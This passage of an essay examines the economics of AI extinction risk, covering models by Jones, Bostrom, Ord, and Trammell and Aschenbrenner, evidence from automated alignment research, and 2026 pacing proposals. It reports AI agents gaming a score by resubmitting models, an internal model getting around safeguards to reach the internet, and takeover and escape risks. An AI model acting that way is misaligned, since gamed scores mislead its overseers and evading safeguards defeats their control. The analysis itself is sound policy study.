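(1 + 0.1 × 20) ÷ 0.9 = 3.3 units.

A developer who counts only its own loss would launch for

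(1 + 0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.9 = 2.2 units.

Neither figure includes the losses of everyone else in the world.

Jones worries that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual extinction risk, a leader with logarithmic utility would run it for 40 years, even if everyone else wanted to stop after four and a half.

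### An uncertain risk

The models also assume that society knows how large the danger is. Suppose instead that AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 2% annual risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, a society that could not find out which was true would run AI for about five years and accept nearly a 5% chance of extinction. If a reliable test could show beforehand whether AI was safe, society could use safe AI for as long as it liked and avoid the extinction risk by never starting dangerous AI.

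*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that this kind of work also assumes that misaligned superintelligence would harm people, whereas Bostrom allows that it might not kill everyone.

### Life without AI

Jones's stopping rule compares AI with an economy that never grows. This overstates AI's benefit, because people would keep getting richer without it. The second model in his working paper and Growiec and Prettner's model both correct for this. With γ = 2 and no change in the death rate, the highest extinction risk worth taking for 10% growth is 12.2% if the alternative is no growth, but 4.9% if it is 2% growth.

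A world without advanced AI could also be more dangerous than the models assume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that much of this literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, growth can reduce the risk by bringing better defences sooner and making people rich enough to pay for them.

Suppose existing weapons carry a 0.1% annual risk of extinction until somebody invents a defence. If the defence took 100 years, the total risk would be 9.5%. If AI produced it in ten years, the risk from the weapons would be 1%. Society could then accept an extinction risk of up to about 8.6% from AI on survival grounds alone.

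Growiec and Prettner think existing dangers are much too small for this to matter. They add that AI could increase those dangers, for example by designing pathogens. If the annual risk from weapons were 0.01%, the acceptable risk from AI in this example would fall to about 0.9%.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The acceptable risk varies widely with a person's consumption. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a 2% annual risk of extinction, the average American would never start AI. Someone with half the average American's consumption would run it for more than five years and accept a total extinction risk of 10%, because extra money would improve their life much more. Jones suggests that poor countries may therefore be more willing than rich ones to accept the risk.

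People would benefit only if the new wealth reached them. In the earlier case with γ = 2 and a 1% annual risk, AI raises average consumption by 57%. If everyone receives an equal share, that gain justifies a total extinction risk of up to 5.7%. If only a tenth of the population receives it, the highest acceptable risk falls to 1.4%, and the other nine-tenths would bear that risk without gaining anything.

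## How future generations change the comparison

In his case for hurrying, Bostrom counts only people alive today. An impersonal view also includes people who might live in future, and there could be so many of them that today's eight billion would barely matter. On this view, a long wait for superintelligence would lose very little of the total value at stake, while extinction would lose almost all of it. Supporters of faster progress reply that waiting is dangerous too, because something else may destroy civilisation in the meantime.

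### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

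These figures seem to make speed urgent, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now will probably speed up or delay technology by decades at most. Suppose humanity's future would last a billion years, each as valuable as the next. A year's delay loses a billionth of it, but extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of

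0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years.

Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of extinction, ten more years of safety research would lower the risk to 19%, and humanity would last a billion years if it survived the launch. Launching now gives an expected future of 800 million years, and waiting gives about 810 million. The delay subtracts about eight years from the expected future, while the lower risk adds ten million.

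The argument works even if the future is shorter. If it lasted only 100,000 years, a percentage point would still be worth 1,000 years of delay.

Counting future generations makes the best wait before launch much longer in Bostrom's later timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about those alive today would wait 9.4 years and launch at a 19% risk. With a billion-year future at stake and no other dangers, the best wait is about 169 years, by which time the risk is roughly 1 in 100 million. Bostrom had already argued in the 2003 paper that someone with a person-affecting view should care more about speed, because existing people have to survive long enough to benefit.

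### When faster progress has lasting value

Faster progress could still be worth having if it did not add to the risk. Ord shows in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that the value of faster progress depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose humanity has 1,000 years left, and the value of each year rises steadily from 1 unit today to 10 at the end. A burst of progress puts everything one year ahead. If an outside event such as an asteroid fixes the end date, people skip a year worth 1 and gain an extra year worth 10, so the future improves by 9 units. But if humanity's own technology causes the end, that also comes a year sooner, so people skip a year worth 1 and gain nothing in return. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares this to skipping a good early track on an album, which gets you to the best songs sooner but means you hear one song fewer.

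A permanent speed-up matters more than a one-time advance. If progress always ran 1% faster, humanity would be about ten years ahead after 1,000 years. The next table uses Ord's formulas with these invented numbers.

| Change | End date fixed | Progress brings the end forward |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead, once | +9 | −1 |
| Progress 1% faster for good | +45 | −54 |
| Extinction risk one percentage point lower | +55 | +55 |

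If the future lasted a million years instead of 1,000 and reached the same level, the values in the last two rows would be 1,000 times larger, but those in the first would not change. Then AI that put civilisation a century ahead would justify an extra extinction risk of only about 0.016%, even with a fixed end date.

Ord warns that many developments that seem to speed up progress permanently only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. Farming, for example, arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Similarly, if people will eventually build superintelligence, building it sooner is a one-time advance, however much it speeds up progress afterwards.

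Ord does not conclude that progress is bad. Real progress is uneven, and advances in defensive technology or collective wisdom could lower the risk of extinction. He also notes that moving ahead by a year might let humanity skip a year of danger. The main argument for speed on the impersonal view rests on that possibility.

### Yearly risk and transition risk

Nuclear weapons create what is often called a state risk, which adds up every year the weapons exist. A transition risk comes from a single step, such as launching the first superintelligence. Waiting to take that step may reduce the transition risk, but it prolongs exposure to the state risk.

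In Binder's 2021 model, as Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the "proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard". Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. If another year of research would raise the chance of a successful launch from 90% to 91%, waiting is worthwhile, because the proportional gain of 1.1% is far more than the 0.1% risk. If it would raise the chance only from 99% to 99.1%, the gain and the risk are about equal, and it is time to launch.

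If the launch risk falls at a continuous rate r and the yearly risk is h, the rule is to launch when the launch risk reaches

p* = h ÷ (h + r).

The next table applies it to the example with a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year. It assumes that a successful superintelligence would end all other risks of extinction.

| Yearly risk from other dangers | Best wait | Risk at launch | Overall chance of survival |
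|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 59 years | 0.09% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 17 years | 8.7% | 77% |

Even a small yearly risk therefore cuts the best wait from 169 years to a few decades. But with a yearly risk of 0.1%, it is still four times as long as the best wait for people alive today.

These waits depend on safety research continuing to reduce the launch risk for decades. If that risk stopped falling at 20%, further waiting would only add danger. If only superintelligence could end the yearly risk, even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would be better than waiting forever, because the yearly risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway. So it matters a great deal whether civilisation can become safe in some other way.

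### The time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. They argue that faster growth can lower the total risk even if it raises the risk per year, because humanity spends fewer years in danger.

Suppose that today's technology carries a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction and lasts for 100 years. The next stage carries a 0.5% yearly risk and also lasts 100 years, after which better defences make the risk negligible. The total risk is

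1 − e^(−(0.1 + 0.5)) = 45%.

If technology advanced twice as fast, each stage would last 50 years and the total risk would be 26%. People would face the more dangerous technology 50 years earlier, so the acceleration would look reckless at the time.

Stopping at today's technology would keep the yearly risk at 0.1% indefinitely. The cumulative risk would reach 26% after about 300 years and 45% after 600, and would keep rising towards certainty. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner say permanent stagnation makes catastrophe inevitable if current technology is at all dangerous.

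But something "inevitable" could still take a very long time. If today's yearly risk were 0.001%, the cumulative risk would take about 60,000 years to reach 45%. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly argues that staying put might be better than continuing if the danger is low now and much higher later.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the danger might fall. As people get richer, they value survival more and give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk then rises before it falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. In their main illustration, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving all of this risk. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the yearly risk to 0.12% at first, but increase the overall chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points.

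That gain is modest, and if AI provided the ten-year leap, a one-time extinction risk of more than 1.1% from the AI itself would cancel it. In the same illustration, AI that immediately ended every other danger would be worth an extinction risk of up to 35%. The case for accepting a dangerous AI on these grounds therefore depends on how much other danger it would remove, and faster growth alone would not remove much.

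### When faster growth raises the risk

In the model, civilisation can avoid an eventual catastrophe only if people value safety enough, and value it more as they get richer. This requires risk aversion (γ in the previous section) to be above 1. At lower values, people keep accepting too much risk in exchange for more consumption. Safety spending must also be effective enough that risk would fall if society kept consumption constant and spent all its new wealth on safety.

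The philosopher David Thorstad doubted an earlier version of the model, in which the danger came from consumption. According to a *Summary* of his argument, new technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks, so there is less reason to expect growth to end them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current version avoids this problem because risk now depends on technology and the policies that control it.

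Those policies have to be good, however. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. In that example, civilisation has some chance of surviving at the original pace and none at the faster one. Governments might also act too late. Growiec and Prettner point out that if AI's values became fixed before people recognised the danger, society might never adopt the safeguards, however rich it was.

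The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together. If AI made it easier to design a pathogen in 2030 but improved vaccines only in 2040, civilisation would be in more danger for those ten years than it would have been without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccine development while discouraging dangerous research may lower the risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology.

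Transition risks are different because going faster does not by itself reduce them. Suppose humanity will try ten risky experiments, each with a 1% chance of causing extinction. The total risk is 9.6% whether the experiments take ten years or a hundred. If rushing doubled the danger of each, the total would be 18.3%. If people stopped after five experiments at the original 1% risk, it would be 4.9%. Faster growth can still help if one safety measure protects against several experiments, as testing wastewater for new diseases might. But much of the danger from superintelligence is a transition risk, and hurrying leaves less time to make the transition safe.

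In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the growth rate that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), growth can be too fast if rushing makes experiments more dangerous, but the safest rate is still above zero as long as there is any yearly risk. This is a good argument against stopping all progress, but it doesn't show that the present pace of AI development is below the safest rate. It also isn't an argument against regulation, because growth lowers the risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model largely by bringing strict safety rules sooner.

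### Would a future without advanced AI stagnate?

Some people who care most about the distant future argue that humanity will never settle other star systems or master biology without advanced AI, so giving up AI would mean permanent stagnation. If so, the loss would be almost as bad as extinction. Suppose humanity would survive for 100,000 years without AI and a billion years with it. Launching AI would then give a longer expected future at any extinction risk below 99.99%, a higher threshold than Bostrom's 97%.

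The first premise is that people could not make the necessary discoveries themselves. AI would probably make them much sooner, but people could still make them slowly. If AI needed 100 years and people took 100 times as long, people would make the discoveries in 10,000 years. By the logic of astronomical waste, that delay is trivial because it takes up only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future.

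Human research might stall before then, because ideas are getting harder to find and birth rates are falling. If the number of researchers kept shrinking by the same percentage each year, total future research would be finite and technology would level off. This possibility is probably the best reason to take the premise seriously, but it assumes that the population keeps shrinking for centuries and that simpler AI never makes up for the missing researchers.

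Civilisation also has to survive the longer wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year, which adds up to at most about 1.1% over 10,000 years. If human technology posed a 0.1% risk each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than 1 in 20,000. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war could therefore be a strong reason to hurry, though asteroids and volcanoes are a weak one.

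The last premise is that a world without AI would stay that way. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, describes the present human condition as "metastable": it can last for a while, but over long periods humanity will probably either die out or reach technological maturity. He also suggests that, unless civilisation collapses, people will eventually develop every generally useful technology. A worldwide ban on AI would have to survive every change of government and every attempt to cheat. If the ban had a 1% chance of ending each century, its chance of lasting 100,000 years would be about 1 in 23,000. A regime that used AI to enforce the ban could last longer, but that world would have advanced AI.

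Permanent stagnation is therefore possible but far from certain. Even a modest chance of it matters when deciding whether to pause. Suppose a pause would cut the extinction risk from AI from 20% to 10%, but might become permanent and lose nearly all of the future's value. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of its becoming permanent is below

1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 11%.

### Do possible people count?

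All these comparisons assume that it is a loss if happy people never exist. Many people doubt this. Somebody who is never born does not miss being alive, so it is hard to say whom extinction would deprive, apart from the people it killed. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on a person-affecting view, extinction would be a disaster of roughly the same order as poverty or disease, unless existing people might live long enough to enjoy the vast future themselves.

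The person-affecting view also makes it hard to explain what is wrong with leaving distant generations a damaged world. Almost any major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born. If a government poisoned the soil for 500 years, the people living 400 years from now could not complain that it had made them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. Yet most of us think the government would have done something wrong. This suggests that future people matter in some way, but not necessarily that we have a duty to create as many of them as possible.

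Future people could together outweigh everyone alive today even if each counted for very little. If Earth supported 10 billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived to 100, there would be 10^17 future lives. If each counted a millionth as much as a life today, together they would still count more than 12 times as much as everyone now alive. Someone who rejects that result has to limit the total weight of the future, or hold that duties to existing people are of a different kind.

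### Discounting the future

Discounting the distant future also reduces its importance. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a billion-year future is worth as much as 100 years at full value. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about one year instead of ten million.

Ord accepts that there are good reasons to discount money, because people can invest it and will probably be richer in future and need it less. But these reasons do not apply to well-being, since a toothache in 2126 will hurt as much as one today. He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when benefits go to others, including future generations.

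The chance that humanity will not survive is a better reason to discount the future. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.1% forever, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, and removing one percentage point of risk would be worth a ten-year delay. People who think civilisation will always be in great danger should therefore put less value on surviving the next few decades. The astronomical waste argument depends on the time of perils ending, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that writers have mostly asserted this with little defence.

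### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Suppose a project has a one in a trillion chance of saving 10^29 future lives. Its expected benefit is 10^17 lives, so a strict expected-value calculation ranks it above a project guaranteed to save all eight billion people now alive. Most people would call that absurd, especially since nobody can tell a one in a trillion chance from one in a quadrillion. Critics suspect that any reasoning that leads to this conclusion contains a mistake at an earlier step.

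Bostrom gave another reason for caution in a 2014 talk. He says an ordinary person probably does not value living for a billion years a million times as much as living for a hundred. When the stakes are unlimited, each new argument can reverse the conclusion. He uses voting as an example. One vote almost never decides an election, so voting seems pointless. But the result affects millions of people, so voting seems worthwhile. Then again, in a close election about half the voters must be backing the worse candidate, so perhaps your judgement is no better than a coin toss. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the reversals end with this third argument.

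This objection is strongest against small projects with speculative effects. The risk of extinction from AI may be well above one in a trillion, and it would matter even if nobody counted future generations. A 1% risk to eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. But about 62 million people die each year from other causes. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, removing that 1% risk would justify a delay of at most about 15 months.

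## Whether slowing AI development buys safety

If only people alive today count, delaying superintelligence by a year would lose at most about 62 million lives, or 0.8% of the world's population. The delay saves lives overall if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. That reduction is about 4% of a 20% risk but nearly 40% of a 2% risk. The case for delay therefore depends on how fast the risk falls during the delay, which also determines Bostrom's best waiting times. Nobody has measured that rate, and the nearest evidence is about how quickly safety research is progressing.

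### Faults that researchers can measure

Safety research can move quickly when progress is easy to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten common faults, such as deception and agreeing with users' mistakes. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

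The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the researchers.

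The comparison gave the agents an advantage. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the result, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so many attempts were affordable.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had similar success with a different problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a version of this problem if they have to supervise AI that is cleverer than they are. Anthropic reports that after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents' method closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers.

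These results suggest that even a short delay could be useful for fixing known faults, but they do not measure how much the danger would fall. The small models were never dangerous, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit, close to the released model's 72%, but the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

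Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults may be too new or too rare to have a test, and that others may appear only after a model has worked for days. Agents could not make hundreds of quick attempts to fix such faults, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

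Early progress could therefore be misleading. Suppose the total risk is 20%, with 5 percentage points from faults that have good tests and 15 from faults that do not. Each year, research halves the first part but cuts the second by only 2%. In the first year the total drops by 2.8 points, to 17.2%, which easily justifies the delay. In the fifth year it drops by only 0.4 points, to 13.7%, which does not justify another year's delay if only people alive today count.

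### Research without a score

When research has no automatic score, someone has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing and whether the results are sound. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing faults that already had tests. They cite a warning by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may not notice the errors.

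This is a problem for any plan that relies on AI to do most of the safety research during a delay. If agents judge as poorly in safety research as they did in the open-ended projects that Kirgis and colleagues set, people will have to make the research decisions. Wen and colleagues say they already have far more promising ideas than researchers to work on them. Poor judgement matters less when attempts are quick and easy to score, because agents that can try 150 methods in two days do not need to know in advance which will work. On the measurable faults, 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

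We cannot use any of these findings to estimate how much the risk of catastrophe falls each year. They are all consistent with Bostrom's example of 10% a year, and also with 1% or 50%.

### What each proposal would delay

Yudkowsky and Soares want the longest delay, a worldwide treaty against building superintelligence with no end date. Most proposals that gained support in 2026 are for "pacing", or controlling the speed of development without stopping it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares this to "flattening the curve" but complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve.

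In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The request is for the means to slow development, and would not itself cause any delay.

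Amodei goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wants companies to slow down enough to develop AI safely, though he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks of new models and admit outside evaluators, and testers could block training and release. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. If safety and security fell too far behind a model's abilities, the company could not train or deploy it.

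Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also postponed training its next generation of models from November until at least January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. The transfers matter because a delay does little good unless people use it to make AI safer.

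In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulate these waits with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by about five weeks. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped pacing might gain.

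*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to agree on something more durable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, though elifland and romeo would ideally combine the two.

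| Proposal | What it would slow | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Superintelligence, worldwide | No end date |
| Employees' letter | Automated AI development, once the tools exist | Not specified |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much stronger model to improve the next | 60–90 days per model; a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 126 days |
| Anthropic's current wait | The same, at one company | 14 days per model; about 37 days in the same calculation |
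| Larsen and Dean's cap | Research on making AI more capable | About a year |
| Differential technological development | At most, the most dangerous technologies | No general delay |

The next table shows what delays of different lengths would achieve if the risk started at 20%. The starting risk and the rates are invented.

| Delay | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
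| 37 days | 19.98% | 19.8% | 18.6% |
| 126 days | 19.9% | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| 1 year | 19.8% | 18.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 years | 18.1% | 7.0% | 0.02% |

A delay of a few months greatly reduces risk only if safety improves very quickly, but a smaller reduction can still be worthwhile because a short delay also does little harm. A 126-day delay would lead to at most about 21 million deaths, equivalent to a risk of 0.27 percentage points. It would lower the risk from AI by about 0.7 points if that risk falls by 10% a year, but by only 0.07 points if it falls by 1% a year.

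All these limits would be hard to enforce without knowing what companies do with their computers. A company could obey a waiting period on the machines that inspectors watch and break it on the others. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports.

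### Speeding up protection instead

Differential technological development means developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against. Suppose AI will make a new kind of cyberattack possible in two years, but the defence will take three. Slowing AI to delay the attack by a year would close the gap, but finishing the defence a year sooner would also close it, without delaying cures and economic growth.

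AI companies already do some of this. Parekh reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, with its models doing much of the searching. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on making AI more capable. Moving some of the customers' share to safety research, mostly early on, leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the main example, this shift cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if AI is assumed to be less dangerous. In both cases, the total hazard, which adds up the risk at each moment of the period, falls by about half. The best rule that also slows capability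 research lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one more percentage point.

If this is right, companies could gain most of the safety of a modest slowdown without slowing down. But the result depends on assumptions about how much risk each unit of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan also limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the model does not cover a ten-year pause.

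Speeding up protective technology is also less useful when the same technology can endanger people, as programs that find security flaws can. Some dangers may have no separate defence. If the only protection against a misaligned superintelligence is knowing how to align it, and that research takes longer than building the system, developers will still have to wait for the research.

### Rivals that do not stop

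A delay that binds only some developers may only change who builds superintelligence first. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Amodei estimates, according to Parekh, that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and a one-year delay all of it.

Slowing American AI development might slow China's too. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's AI computing power, about nine times China's, is a more important advantage than its lead in months. As AI takes over more research, that computing power can run more automated researchers as well as more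 experiments. The United States might then be able to let its lead in months shrink without losing its overall advantage.

Parrack thinks this could go wrong if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies shared their country's ninefold advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a unified Chinese project. A Chinese breakthrough in algorithms could outweigh that advantage.

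The objection is weaker if the rival slows down as well. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far short of an agreement to slow development, which each side would need to be able to verify. A treaty like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want would need almost every capable country to join and stay in.

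### Could waiting make the next step more dangerous?

Companies might stop training new models while factories kept making chips. If the supply of AI computing power doubled every year, a company that resumed training after three years could use eight times as much as before. If algorithms also kept becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year, the effective increase would be about 125-fold. AI might then become far more capable in one jump, without the intermediate models that could have revealed a problem. Leicht thinks pausing and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder.

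The jump would probably be smaller in practice, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models. A treaty could also restrict chip production. Larsen and Dean's cap would let research continue slowly and shift more chips to serving customers, but companies could quickly switch those chips back to research if the cap ended.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would let training continue and delay only the use of new models inside the company. The wait could start at ten days and rise to 90 as problems became harder to find. During that time, staff could use a model only to test its safety. This would avoid a build-up of untried algorithms, but a company might end up holding a very powerful model that a thief could steal or that could escape during testing.

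Some safety research also needs the newest models, because a fault that appears only in a strong system can't be studied in a weak one. Chen and colleagues used a recent model in their research. This supports Bostrom's view that the most useful time to pause is after building a powerful system but before deploying it fully. Anthropic's 14-day wait fits that pattern, because its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work.

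### Permanent rules and favoured companies

A temporary restriction can stay in place after it is no longer needed. An official who lifts it may be blamed for the next accident, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if AI had found a cure. A permanent worldwide ban could deprive humanity of most of what advanced AI might have made possible.

Lawmakers could make a restriction expire after two years unless they renewed it, but it might lapse while the danger remained. Amodei would instead tie some limits to safety, so that a company could proceed once its safeguards were good enough. That is sensible in principle, but no existing test can show that a superintelligence has less than, say, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the law required such proof, the limit could accidentally become a permanent ban.

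Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He means that established companies could use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Suppose testing and audits cost each company $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million a year.

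Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of this objection. A waiting period could also help smaller rivals catch up. But a start-up would have to comply in full as soon as it became a serious competitor, and the established companies would have an advantage in shaping the tests. Parekh reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published the plan. Investors evidently did not expect it to harm the company much, though we can't tell why from one morning's trading. The plan might make AI safer even if it also benefits Anthropic, so lawmakers have to judge the rules by their effects.

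### The politics of slowing down in 2026

Slowing AI development became a mainstream proposal in a few months. In June Amodei asked for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). When he called for pacing AI development in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, agreed within hours, Parekh reports. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, did not agree. He calls warnings that AI could wipe out humanity nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), and Trump called such fears a "hoax".

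OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around safeguards to reach the internet without permission. In November, its leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

Researchers also appear to support a slower pace, but the majority in the survey Sandle reported includes both those who would slow frontier development and those who would stop it. Some might want a 60-day wait and others a permanent ban, so lawmakers cannot tell from this majority which proposal researchers would accept.

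Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of new restrictions. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, whereas many opponents of regulation want a federal law to override state laws.

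Anthropic's waits are voluntary until Congress acts, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei announced the waits, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.
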